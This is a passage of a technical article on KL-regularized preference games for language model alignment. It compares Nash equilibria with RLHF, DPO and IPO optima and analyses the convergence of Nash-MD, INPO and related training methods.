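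*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) proves a related bound for games with any number of players. Its agents incur a KL penalty for deviating from an "anchor" policy that imitates human players. In the long run, their divergence from the anchor is at most an upper bound on the possible payoff, divided by the penalty strength. With win probability as the payoff, this would be 1/τ, which the symmetry of the preference game halves to 1/(2τ).

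The limit is loose when the penalty is strong. At τ = 1 the limit is 0.5 nats, but the equilibrium of the skewed cycle is only 0.004 nats from the reference. For large τ, the divergence is approximately V/(2τ²), where V is the variance of the win rates P(y ≻ μ) over responses drawn from μ. In the skewed cycle, V is about 0.0088, which gives the 0.004 nats. Doubling an already strong penalty therefore cuts the remaining divergence by about three quarters.

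Developers could also limit the divergence directly instead of penalizing it, by requiring both players to choose policies within a fixed number of nats of μ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that an equilibrium of this restricted game is also an equilibrium of the penalized game for some penalty strength. In the skewed cycle, a limit of 0.349 nats gives the same policy as a penalty of τ = 0.1. A limit above 0.511 nats has no effect, because it allows the uniform policy.

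Because π_τ is an equilibrium, only a policy farther from μ than π_τ can beat it more than half the time. π_τ therefore wins at least half the time against every policy within K_τ nats of μ.

### The limit of a weak penalty

As τ approaches zero, the regularized equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the unregularized game. If that game has several equilibria, the limit is the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ. This holds if there are finitely many responses and both games allow only responses that μ can produce.

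Let π₀ be any unregularized equilibrium. No policy beats π₀ more than half the time, so P(π_τ ≻ π₀) is at most 1/2. But the equilibrium inequality, with π₀ as the opponent, says that P(π_τ ≻ π₀) is at least 1/2 + τ(K_τ − KL(π₀, μ)). Both can hold only if

K_τ ≤ KL(π₀, μ).

So at every τ, the regularized equilibrium is at least as close to μ as every unregularized equilibrium is.

As τ shrinks to zero, the penalty terms in the inequality vanish, so any limit point of the regularized equilibria wins at least half the time against every opponent and is therefore an unregularized equilibrium. The bound on divergence from μ still holds in the limit, so no other unregularized equilibrium is closer to μ. There is only one closest equilibrium, because any mixture of unregularized equilibria is also an equilibrium, and an even mixture of two equally close ones would be closer than either. The regularized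 equilibria must therefore converge to it.

The reference can affect the result even when the penalty is vanishingly small. The four-response game from the discussion of uniqueness has a range of unregularized equilibria, and the one that the limit selects depends on the reference. With a uniform reference, the limit gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.29, 0.41, 0.18 and 0.12. With a reference that gives D probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the limit is about 0.27, 0.47, 0.07 and 0.20.

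How quickly the reference loses its influence depends on the preferences. With two responses and a clear majority, the less popular response's probability shrinks exponentially in 1/τ. In the skewed cycle, the approach is much slower. Dividing the fixed-point equation for A by the one for C gives

log(π(A)/π(C)) = log 8 + 0.3(3π(B) − 1)/τ.

When τ is near zero, A and C have almost equal probabilities and the left side is almost zero, so B's probability is about 1/3 − 2.3τ and C's is about 1/3 + 2.3τ. Reducing τ tenfold brings both probabilities about ten times closer to 1/3.

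Game theorists often add a small penalty to help compute an equilibrium. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) solves an entropy-regularized game to find an equilibrium of the original game. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, so as the bonus shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the most evenly spread of the original equilibria. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) extends the idea to games played over several steps and proves that the regularization weight bounds the distance between the equilibria of the regularized and original games. Both papers use the regularized game only as a way to solve the original one. In preference training, by contrast, developers may want the policy to stay near μ for its own sake.

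### How much an opponent can gain

The equilibrium inequality also bounds exploitability. A policy that always gives response y has a divergence of log(1/μ(y)) from the reference. Taking it as the opponent gives

P(y ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ(log(1/μ(y)) − K_τ).

A common response under μ can therefore gain only a little when τ is small. A rare one might gain much more.

In the skewed cycle, the bound for C is 69.5% at τ = 0.1, compared with an actual win rate of 60.6%. At τ = 0.01, the bound is 51.8% and the actual rate is 50.8%. The bound is higher because it covers the case where y has probability one in equilibrium. Replacing log(1/μ(y)) with log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) turns the inequality into an equality, but that version can be used only after solving the game.

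*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* has a similar result for two-player zero-sum games: its long-run policies form an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to the penalty strength. A small penalty keeps the error small in games with a modest number of moves.

The bound is much weaker for language models, because any particular long response is extremely improbable. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a reference probability of e^−100. At τ = 0.01, the bound on its win rate is 1/2 + 1 − 0.01K_τ. The divergence K_τ is at most 50 nats at this τ, so the bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out. The same is true for any response whose reference probability is e^(−1/τ) or less. τ would have to be 0.0005 or less to guarantee that the e^−100 response wins at most 55% of the time, whatever K_τ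 is.

The bound is loose, but the equilibrium probability itself can also be tiny. Suppose everyone prefers this response to all the others and is indifferent among the rest. By the two-response formula, its log-odds are −100 under the reference and −50 in equilibrium, so the model would return it about twice in 10²² runs. Its probability would exceed one half only if τ were below 0.005, so the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues chose would not be low enough.

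Grouping responses makes the situation less severe. A good answer usually has a huge number of acceptable wordings, and if people judge them alike, μ(y) in the bound becomes the total reference probability of the group. If 1% of the reference model's responses are of the better kind, the bound at τ = 0.01 is at most 54.6%. The penalty is therefore compatible with low exploitability when the reference model sometimes produces the better kind of answer, but provides no such assurance when it almost never does.

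### Does the penalty misstate people's preferences?

Some researchers regard the shift away from the unregularized equilibrium as a defect. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that methods which solve the regularized game end up "failing to accurately reflect true human preferences". They also note that a stronger penalty makes training converge faster but moves its target farther from the original equilibrium. In the convergence result they use, each step divides the bound on the remaining error by 1 + ητ, where η is the step size. The largest step size the result allows is proportional to τ, so when τ is small, halving it requires about four times as many steps to reach the same bound.

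Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) object in *COMAL* that the regularized equilibrium generally lacks the unregularized equilibrium's 50% guarantee, which they call "robust alignment". Their example is a cycle in which b beats a and c beats b with probability 0.9 each, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The unregularized equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. They ran a training method designed for the regularized game, and it settled on a different policy.

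In such an example, the penalty can make the equilibrium policy only modestly easier to beat. If the reference is their starting policy, which gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is about 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45, and the best opposing response wins 53% of the time. But all three responses are common under this reference, so the example doesn't show how much easier to beat the policy can become when a response is rare.

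The usual reply is that developers have only an estimate of people's preferences, and that the estimate is least reliable far from μ. The unregularized equilibrium computed from this estimate is guaranteed an expected win rate of at least 50% against any other policy only under the estimated preferences, which may differ from those of real people.

This reply works only if the errors are larger for unusual responses. Suppose the estimate were within ε of P on every pair. The unregularized equilibrium wins at least half the time against every opponent under the estimate, so it would win at least 1/2 − ε of the time under the true preferences. Developers could then drop the penalty and keep almost all of the guarantee. The regularized equilibrium could lose the same ε, plus the bias from the penalty. When τ is small, errors within this bound can still change the policy a lot, as in the earlier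 example of a near-tie, but the old and new policies would be almost equally good.

The case for the penalty is stronger when a preference model badly overrates a rare kind of response. Suppose the reference model produces such a response once in a million runs, and the preference model estimates that people prefer it to ordinary responses 90% of the time. The log-odds of this kind of response are −13.8 under the reference model, and the preference term adds 0.4/τ. Its equilibrium probability is therefore 0.3% at τ = 0.05 and 99.8% at τ = 0.02.

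Which policy is better depends on whether the estimate is right. If people actually prefer ordinary responses 90% of the time, the policy at τ = 0.02 loses about 90% of comparisons with the reference model, while the policy at τ = 0.05 is almost unaffected. If the estimate is right, the policy at τ = 0.02 is a real improvement, which the policy at τ = 0.05 misses. The penalty depends only on how rare a response is, so it suppresses a real improvement as strongly as an error of the same size. The objection to the penalty depends on the preference model's high ratings for rare responses being mostly right, and the reply depends on many of them being wrong.

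Training experiments offer some support for the penalty. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran in their example, found that versions with the KL term generally scored higher than versions without it on three benchmarks of chat quality, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. These benchmarks use separate language models as judges, so the higher scores don't come only from fitting the preference model used in training, but they still don't show what people would prefer.

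Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 rounds, once with no penalty for diverging from the reference and twice with penalties of about 0.0007 and 0.003 in units of τ. The run without a penalty improved fastest at first, but it soon fell behind and its responses grew rapidly longer. Its best model won 45% of the time against the best model from the run with the smaller penalty and 48% against the best from the run with the larger penalty. The best model trained with the smaller penalty beat the best trained with the larger one 54% of the time, although those two runs also differed in step size.

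The paper's method, which moves the reference during training to remove the bias, did best. It beat the version with the smaller penalty 51.3% of the time on the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, a margin within sampling error. More importantly, the same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the results, so the estimate of P was correct by construction. The results are therefore evidence about the stability of training, but they can't show whether a penalty protects against errors in the estimate.

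There is similar evidence from a version of the board game Diplomacy in which seven players fight over territory without communicating. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* compares agents that search for an equilibrium with and without a penalty for departing from a policy trained on human games. An agent with a small penalty scored about 5% higher than agents with none, and it predicted human moves better. Its payoff estimates came from a network trained on human games, so they may have been less reliable for moves that humans rarely make. However, its six opponents all imitated human players, which favors an agent that expects human moves. The gain may therefore be weak evidence about errors in the payoffs.

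*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* optimizes a policy to perform well across a range of preference functions around the estimated one. It compares this policy with policies trained by the method of Munos and colleagues at several values of τ, using preferences that differ from the estimate either at random or because some groups of annotators are given more weight. This approach lets developers specify which preferences they are unsure about, whereas a KL penalty discourages departures from the reference regardless of which preferences are uncertain.

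## How does the equilibrium differ from the optimum of a reward model with the same penalty?

Reward-based training and the preference game both reweight the reference policy μ exponentially, the first by each response's reward and the second by its win rate. Unlike a reward, a win rate can't exceed one and depends on what the opponent plays. The two methods can therefore lead to different policies even when preferences contain no cycles and a reward model fits them perfectly.

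### The two formulas

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score r(y) and the score difference alone fixes the preference probability:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The inverse of σ is the logit, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), so the score difference between two responses is the logit of the preference probability. A response that 90% of people prefer to another scores about 2.20 higher. Suppose this model holds exactly, so cycles can't explain any difference between the methods.

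Developers then look for the policy that maximizes the average of r(y) minus β KL(π, μ), where β is the strength of the penalty. This is the same problem as finding a best reply in the preference game, with the reward in place of the win rate, so the solution has the same form:

- RLHF optimum: π(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z
- Regularized equilibrium: π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)/Z

Z again makes the probabilities sum to one, and only the second formula has π on both sides.

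RLHF is also a preference game, but with a different payoff, as Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. Its payoff for playing y against y' is logit P(y ≻ y') instead of P(y ≻ y'). Under Bradley-Terry, this payoff is r(y) − r(y'). Averaged over the opponent's responses, it becomes r(y) minus the opponent's average reward, which is the same for every y. The best reply is therefore the RLHF optimum whatever the opponent's policy, whereas it depends on that policy when the payoff is the probability itself.

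### What the two solutions share

Under Bradley-Terry, a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against every opponent, because σ is increasing. Both methods therefore multiply a response's probability under μ by a larger factor when its score is higher.

The two solutions also agree as the penalty vanishes. When β and τ approach zero, both put all their probability on the top-scoring response, which is the Condorcet winner. If several responses tie for the top score, both divide the probability among them in proportion to μ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, calls the reward version of this limit "preference collapse" because the policy ignores minority preferences. The preference game collapses in the same way whenever Bradley-Terry holds.

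Without a penalty, the exact payoff hardly matters. Shi and colleagues consider games in which the payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability and no two responses tie. They prove that such a game always selects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if Ψ is at least Ψ(1/2) for probabilities above one half and less than Ψ(1/2) for probabilities below it. The logit and the probability itself both meet these conditions. With a penalty, the size of the payoff also matters.

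### How the game's payoff levels off

With two responses, let p be the probability that people prefer the first. The RLHF optimum shifts the reference log-odds by logit(p)/β, and the regularized equilibrium shifts them by (p − 1/2)/τ.

| p | logit(p) | p − 1/2 | β/τ at which the shifts are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 5.5 |
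| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 9.4 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.499 | 13.8 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | none |

When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the reward shift roughly doubles, while the game's shift grows by less than a quarter, because a response that already wins 90% of comparisons can gain at most another 10 percentage points. The equilibrium multiplies the reference odds between two responses by at most exp(1/(2τ)), however strong the preference, while the RLHF optimum can multiply them by an arbitrarily large factor.

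Saturation matters most when the estimate of p is too confident. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which the first response is preferred with true probability 0.8, but everyone in a small sample chose it. With five independent judgments, this happens about a third of the time. The estimate is then 1, the best-fitting score difference is infinite, and the RLHF optimum never gives the second response, for any β. In the preference game, the same error increases the shift only from 0.3/τ to 0.5/τ, so the penalty still has an effect.

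The RLHF optimum can put almost all its probability on an overrated response even when the estimated preference for it is below 1. The response discussed earlier is one that the reference model produces once in a million runs and that the preference model overrates. With τ = 0.05 and β = 0.275, an estimated preference of 0.9 makes both methods shift the log-odds of this response by about 8, which gives it a probability of about 0.3%. If the estimate rises to 0.999, the equilibrium gives it about 2%, but the RLHF optimum gives it more than 99.99%.

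Saturation is a drawback when near-unanimous preferences are real. With the same τ and β but an even reference, a response that 99.9% of people reject appears about once in 22,000 runs under the equilibrium, compared with once in 80 billion under the RLHF optimum. If the response is dangerous, a developer may want the model to learn the difference between 90% and 99.9% opposition. Which payoff is better depends on whether extreme estimates reflect people's preferences or a shortage of data.

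Extreme estimates can also affect pairs that nobody compared. Under Bradley-Terry, the logit for X against Y is the logit for X against Z plus the logit for Z against Y. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which X beats Z with probability 0.99 and Z beats Y with probability 0.02, so X beats Y with probability 0.67. If training yields 0.9801 for the first pair, the prediction for X against Y falls to 0.50. If it yields 0.9999, the prediction rises to 0.995. (The paper reports 0.96 for this last figure, which doesn't match its formula.) A preference model doesn't have to satisfy this addition rule, so a one-percentage-point error on one pair need not cause a large error on another.

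### The argument for a bounded payoff

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mainly criticize Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to recorded comparisons. DPO inverts the RLHF formula, using the fact that a policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant. It adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices as well as possible. If Bradley-Terry holds and there is enough data, the result is the RLHF optimum.

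They suggest that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable to extreme estimates in practice because it trains a separate reward model. Regularization and imperfect fitting keep that model's scores finite even when every recorded judgment on a pair agrees, so the penalty still has some effect on the policy. DPO lacks this unintended protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their remedy is to replace the logit with the preference probability itself. The resulting method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the win rate against a fixed policy ν, the one that generated the comparison data, minus τ KL(π, μ). Its optimum is

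π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ)/Z.

The IPO optimum has the same formula as the regularized equilibrium, except that the opponent is fixed. Both methods use win probabilities between zero and one, so the argument for IPO also supports the preference game's payoff. The two are identical when there are only two responses, because the choice of opponent then doesn't affect the solution, but they generally differ when there are three or more.

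Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to a bounded payoff in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They keep DPO-style training but fit several policies to separate parts of the data, then combine them by a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree. This method targets unreliable estimates specifically, whereas a bounded payoff also weakens the influence of strong preferences that the data support well.

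### How a third response changes the odds

If A and B are the only two responses, people prefer A to B with probability 0.9, μ is uniform and τ is 1, then the equilibrium odds of A to B are exp(0.4), or about 1.49. Suppose a third response, C, loses to both A and B almost every time, and μ is uniform over all three. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are then about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.23, and the odds of A to B fall to about 1.36.

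The odds fall because A's advantage over B counts only when the opponent gives A or B. If the opponent gives C, either response wins. The difference between the win rates of A and B is therefore 0.4(1 − π(C)), which is about 0.31 here.

Adding C doesn't change the odds of A over B in the RLHF optimum. Dividing the optimum's formula for A by its formula for B leaves only the reference odds and the score difference, so at β = 1 the odds stay at 9 to 1. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

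A third response, C, can also raise the odds of A to B in the game. If C's score is midway between theirs, A beats C with probability 0.75 and B beats C with probability 0.25. This difference of 0.5 is larger than the 0.4 difference between A's and B's win probabilities when the opponent responds with A or B, so the odds rise to about 1.54.

These changes are small but can become large when most of the reference model's answers are poor. Let τ be 0.1, and suppose that μ gives A and B probability 0.01 each and C, which stands for all the bad answers, probability 0.98. The equilibrium still gives C a probability of about 0.34. The odds of A to B are about 14 to 1, whereas they would be about 55 to 1 without C. The equilibrium therefore favors the better of two good answers less strongly on prompts where the reference model often fails.

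The RLHF optimum is independent of other responses only once the scores are fixed. If Bradley-Terry doesn't hold exactly, the fitted scores generally depend on which responses developers chose to compare. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data, which connects the scores to the Borda count, a voting rule based on such averages. An ideal preference model doesn't depend on the choice of comparisons, because it estimates each pair separately, but the equilibrium computed from it still depends on which responses the players use.

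Munos and colleagues also show that the two criteria can disagree about the best policy when only some policies are allowed. Their example has three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, log 2 and log 9. If every policy is allowed, both criteria select the third response. Suppose instead that the model must give the first response twice as often as the third. It can still give the second every time, since the other two probabilities are then zero. If it never gives the second, it must give the first with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3.

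This mixture has an average reward of (log 9)/3, or 0.73, compared with log 2, or 0.69, for the second response. Yet the second response beats the mixture with probability 50/99, just over one half. The third response's high score raises the mixture's average reward, but no matter how high that score is, the response's probability of winning a comparison can't exceed 1. A strong KL penalty can approximately impose a similar restriction by penalizing changes to the ratio between two responses' probabilities.

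### Why τ and β are not comparable

The penalty strength τ is in units of win probability per nat, while β is in units of reward per nat. Under Bradley-Terry, rewards are log-odds of preference, so setting τ and β to the same number does not make the two penalties equally strong. If developers double every reward, they must also double β to get the same policy. Win probabilities always run from zero to one, so τ needs no such adjustment.

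No single ratio of β to τ makes the two shifts equal for every preference probability p, as the last column of the table shows. For two nearly tied responses, β = 4τ gives almost equal shifts, because logit(p) is close to 4(p − 1/2) when p is near one half. The required ratio grows with the size of the majority.

Munos and colleagues chose a penalty strength of 0.05 for their RLHF baseline and 0.008 for the preference game. For a preference of 0.9, the two formulas imply similar shifts, about 44 nats for the baseline and 50 for the game, even though the baseline's penalty strength is about six times larger. The game's shift is larger only for majorities below about 94%. A network trained for a limited number of steps may not reach the shifts that the formulas imply.

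The difference in units also affects how to read experiments that use the same values for both penalties. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with versions of IPO and DPO at several penalty strengths. The two performed similarly when the penalty was weak, but IPO's scores fell much faster as it grew. They attribute this to IPO's stronger regularization. Part of the gap comes from the units, because logit(p) is more than four times p − 1/2 for any majority. At the same numerical setting, DPO's target is therefore more than four times as far from the reference in log-odds.

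### Which solution does online DPO have?

The original form of DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses and a preference model judges them. A stationary point is a policy at which the expected training update is zero. Calandriello and colleagues derive the condition for one. Using β for DPO's penalty, and writing h(y) for log(π(y)/μ(y)), it is

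P(y ≻ π) = Σ π(y') σ(β(h(y) − h(y'))), summed over all y', for every y.

The left side is the response's actual win rate against the policy. The right side is the win rate that the policy's implied rewards predict.

If Bradley-Terry holds, the RLHF optimum satisfies the condition, because its implied rewards predict every pair correctly. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that it is a stationary point of online DPO. They also prove that with two responses the regularized equilibrium never is, except when p = 1/2. (Online IPO, by contrast, has the regularized equilibrium as its stationary point.)

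The second result assumes that β and τ are equal. At the equilibrium, τ(h(1) − h(2)) equals p − 1/2, so the implied rewards predict that people prefer the first response with probability σ(p − 1/2). When p is 0.9, this prediction is only 0.60. Online DPO would therefore keep raising the first response's probability until the prediction reached 0.9.

If β can differ from τ, the two solutions can coincide on a single pair of responses. At p = 0.9, setting β to about 5.5τ makes the regularized equilibrium a stationary point of online DPO. At p = 0.99, β must be about 9.4τ, so no single β makes the solutions coincide for a model that must answer prompts with both kinds of pair.

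The equilibrium and the reward model's optimum can also coincide by symmetry when preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model. Calandriello and colleagues point out that in rock, paper, scissors with a uniform reference, the equilibrium is uniform and every response wins half the time against it. The implied rewards are all equal, so they also predict a win rate of one half, and the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO.

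## Do training methods reach the equilibrium?

Several training methods provably converge to the regularized equilibrium if every update is exact. Training a language model only approximates these updates, and published win rates suggest that at least one trained model is far from the equilibrium for its stated penalty.

### Why self-play can circle the equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play switches every round to the best reply to the model's previous answer. In the 0.8 cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a model that answers A would switch to C, then to B, then back to A.

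Smaller steps don't solve the problem on their own. A standard small step is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))/Z,

where t counts the steps and η is the step size. The equilibrium of the 0.8 cycle is the uniform policy u. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over u gives

KL(u, π_{t+1}) = KL(u, π_t) − η P(u ≻ π_t) + log Z.

The uniform policy ties with every policy in this cycle, so the middle term is −η/2. Z is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses drawn from π_t. A policy wins half the time against itself, and the exponential function is convex, so log Z is at least η/2. The distance from the equilibrium therefore never shrinks, and it grows unless the policy is uniform. Near the uniform policy with η = 0.1, the policy takes about 360 steps to complete one loop and ends 5% to 6% farther from the equilibrium than it began.

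With well-chosen step sizes, the average of past policies approaches the equilibrium. But drawing responses from that average means storing many old copies of a large model. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself converges.

A KL penalty pulls the policy inward. Self-play with a penalty has the update

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))/Z.

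In the 0.8 cycle with a uniform μ, a policy near the equilibrium now spirals toward it if η is below 2τ/(τ² + 0.03) and away from it if η is above that limit. At τ = 0.008 the limit is about 0.53. Penalized self-play can therefore converge, but a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues changed the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, is named after mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that includes the updates above. It repeats two steps:

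1. Mix the current policy with the reference: π_mix(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)/Z. This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities.
2. Improve against the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) = π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix))/Z.

The only difference from penalized self-play is that the win rates are against π_mix instead of π_t. The step size shrinks as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), where t is the step number, starting from 0.

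At the first step ητ equals one, so the mixture is μ and the new policy is the best reply to μ. In the 0.8 cycle, for example, the reference might give A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the first step then produces probabilities of 0.491, 0.008 and 0.501, while the equilibrium is 0.472, 0.118 and 0.410. The first step makes B too rare because B loses to A, the response the reference usually gives. In the next few steps the opponent gives C more often, which raises B's probability.

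The convergence proof follows the distance from the equilibrium π* through one round:

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + η(1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_mix)) + 2η².

The equilibrium gets at least one half against any opponent in the penalized game, so the middle term is zero or negative and can be dropped. Each step then shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ητ and adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound would settle at 2η/τ. With the shrinking step size, it becomes

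KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

At τ = 0.008, this bound takes about 125,000 exact steps to fall to one nat. For roughly the first 2,000 steps, it is weaker than the bound already known for the untrained reference, KL(π*, μ) ≤ 1/(2τ) = 62.5 nats. Even at one nat, Pinsker's inequality allows two policies to differ in where they put up to 71% of their probability.

The bound is a worst case, and actual progress can be much faster. In the skewed cycle, the first policy is 0.22 nats from the equilibrium, while the bound is 400 nats.

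An exact step also requires the win rate of every possible response, which no one can compute for a language model. The practical version, Nash-MD-PG, draws one response y from the current policy and one response y' from the mixture. It then changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The theorem assumes that each round solves for the next policy, but this version takes only a single gradient step. It also mixes the two models' next-token distributions one token at a time, because a mixture over complete responses would require a sum over all of them. Token-level mixing gives a different distribution from mixing complete responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the size of the difference to future work.

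The weight on the reference in the mixture is also fixed, for example at 0.125, whereas in the exact method it equals ητ and shrinks to zero. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with a fixed weight w, the mixture settles at the regularized equilibrium for a penalty of τ/(1 − w), and the trained policy settles at the best reply to that mixture under the original τ. With w = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, the mixture's penalty is about 0.0091. The trained policy is still the exact equilibrium for τ if there are only two responses, because the best reply then doesn't depend on the opponent, but it generally isn't if there are three or more.

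### Online IPO and INPO

IPO trains on a fixed set of recorded comparisons. For each pair, it takes the log-odds of the winner over the loser under π, subtracts the same log-odds under μ, and minimizes the squared difference between the result and 1/(2τ). Online IPO uses the same loss but draws both responses from the current policy.

This change of data turns IPO into self-play. Averaged over opponents drawn from π, the win and loss labels for a response y add up to its win rate P(y ≻ π). The squared part of the loss averages to the gradient of the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected update therefore points in the same direction as the self-play gradient, which pushes each response's log-probability in proportion to

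P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)).

At the regularized equilibrium this quantity is the same for every response, so the pushes cancel. The proof shows that the equilibrium is the point where training would stop, but not that training gets there. Calandriello and colleagues also introduce IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the geometric mixture and has the same stopping point as Nash-MD-PG with the same settings.

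*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) instead turns each step of penalized self-play into a regression problem. In round t, developers draw pairs from π_t and record a winner w and a loser l. They then fit the next policy π so that

h = log(π(w)/π(l)) − ητ log(μ(w)/μ(l)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(w)/π_t(l))

is as close as possible to η/2 in squared error.

Fitting each pair of responses y and y' separately would give h = η(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2), but h must be a value for y minus a value for y'. The best fit therefore averages over opponents and gives η(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)), which is what the self-play update requires. INPO needs only a win or loss for each pair, not an estimate of each response's overall win rate.

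The paper proves that KL(π*, π_T) is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), assuming that log(π(y)/μ(y)) stays between −B and B during training. C is the larger of Bτ and 1. For exact updates that start from μ, the assumption holds with B = 1/τ, because two win rates can't differ by more than one. C is then 1, and the bound is four times the one for Nash-MD, which plays against the mixture instead of the current policy. At τ = 0.008, the bound falls to one nat after about 500,000 rounds, while the paper's experiments ran for three rounds.

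### Faster rates

The bounds above shrink in proportion to 1/T, but with a constant step size the bound can shrink exponentially. Wang and colleagues use a 2022 theorem on magnetic mirror descent, which is penalized self-play with a slightly adjusted step size. The theorem holds for step sizes up to τ/L², where L measures how quickly a player's incentives change with the policies. L is at most 1/2 when payoffs are win probabilities, so the error bound can shrink by a factor of 1 + 4τ² at every step. At τ = 0.008, it halves about every 2,700 steps. If training starts from μ, the bound falls below one nat after about 16,000 steps.

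*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (2025) improves on this by adding a trial step. The method moves the policy a trial step, measures the win rates there, and uses them to update the policy from its original position. The trial step approximates the opponent's next move, so the step size no longer has to shrink with τ. The paper proves that the distance from the equilibrium falls in proportion to (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2), where N is the number of preference queries. At τ = 0.008, it would halve about every 87 queries. As with the other rates, a language model that follows the updates only approximately may not achieve this one.

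### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

These rates assume P is known, but developers have to estimate it from comparisons that cost money. In greedy sampling, a simple strategy, they fit a preference model to all the comparisons so far, solve for its equilibrium, draw new responses from that equilibrium, and repeat. Many earlier methods added a bonus for responses whose preference estimates were uncertain. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, no bonus is needed and the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

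The loss in payoff grows at most with the square of the error in P, which helps explain this result. The error typically shrinks like 1/√n after n comparisons, so the loss per round shrinks like 1/n and the total loss grows like log n.

The penalty also gives every response that μ can produce a positive probability, so the policy should eventually collect data on all of them. But a response's equilibrium probability can be smaller than its reference probability by a factor of up to exp(1/τ), which is e^125 at τ = 0.008. A logarithmic guarantee can therefore have a constant that is exponential in 1/τ. Lee and colleagues avoid this exponential factor for their feature-based ("generalized bilinear") preferences by assuming that the features vary enough for comparisons of common responses to be informative about rare ones.

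Without such shared features, greedy sampling corrects overestimates of rare responses much faster than underestimates. When the preference model overrates a rare response, the policy begins to produce it, people compare it with others, and the estimate improves. But the policy almost never produces a rare response that the model underrates, so that error remains. This is the main argument for deliberate exploration, which Ye and colleagues implemented in 2024 by adding a second player that looks for responses whose estimates are uncertain.

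### Moving the reference

The methods described so far converge to the regularized equilibrium, which some researchers regard as a biased target. Developers can remove the bias by solving the penalized game, making its solution the new reference, and solving the game again. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, and COMAL, by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, take this approach.

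The fixed-point equation shows why it works. Let μ_n be the reference in round n, μ_{n+1} the solution of that round's game, and π₀ any unregularized equilibrium that μ_n can produce. Then

log(μ_{n+1}(y)/μ_n(y)) = P(y ≻ μ_{n+1})/τ − log Z.

Average both sides over π₀, average them again over μ_{n+1}, and subtract. The right side becomes (P(π₀ ≻ μ_{n+1}) − 1/2)/τ, which can't be negative because π₀ never loses more than half the time. The left side gives

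KL(π₀, μ_{n+1}) ≤ KL(π₀, μ_n) − KL(μ_{n+1}, μ_n).

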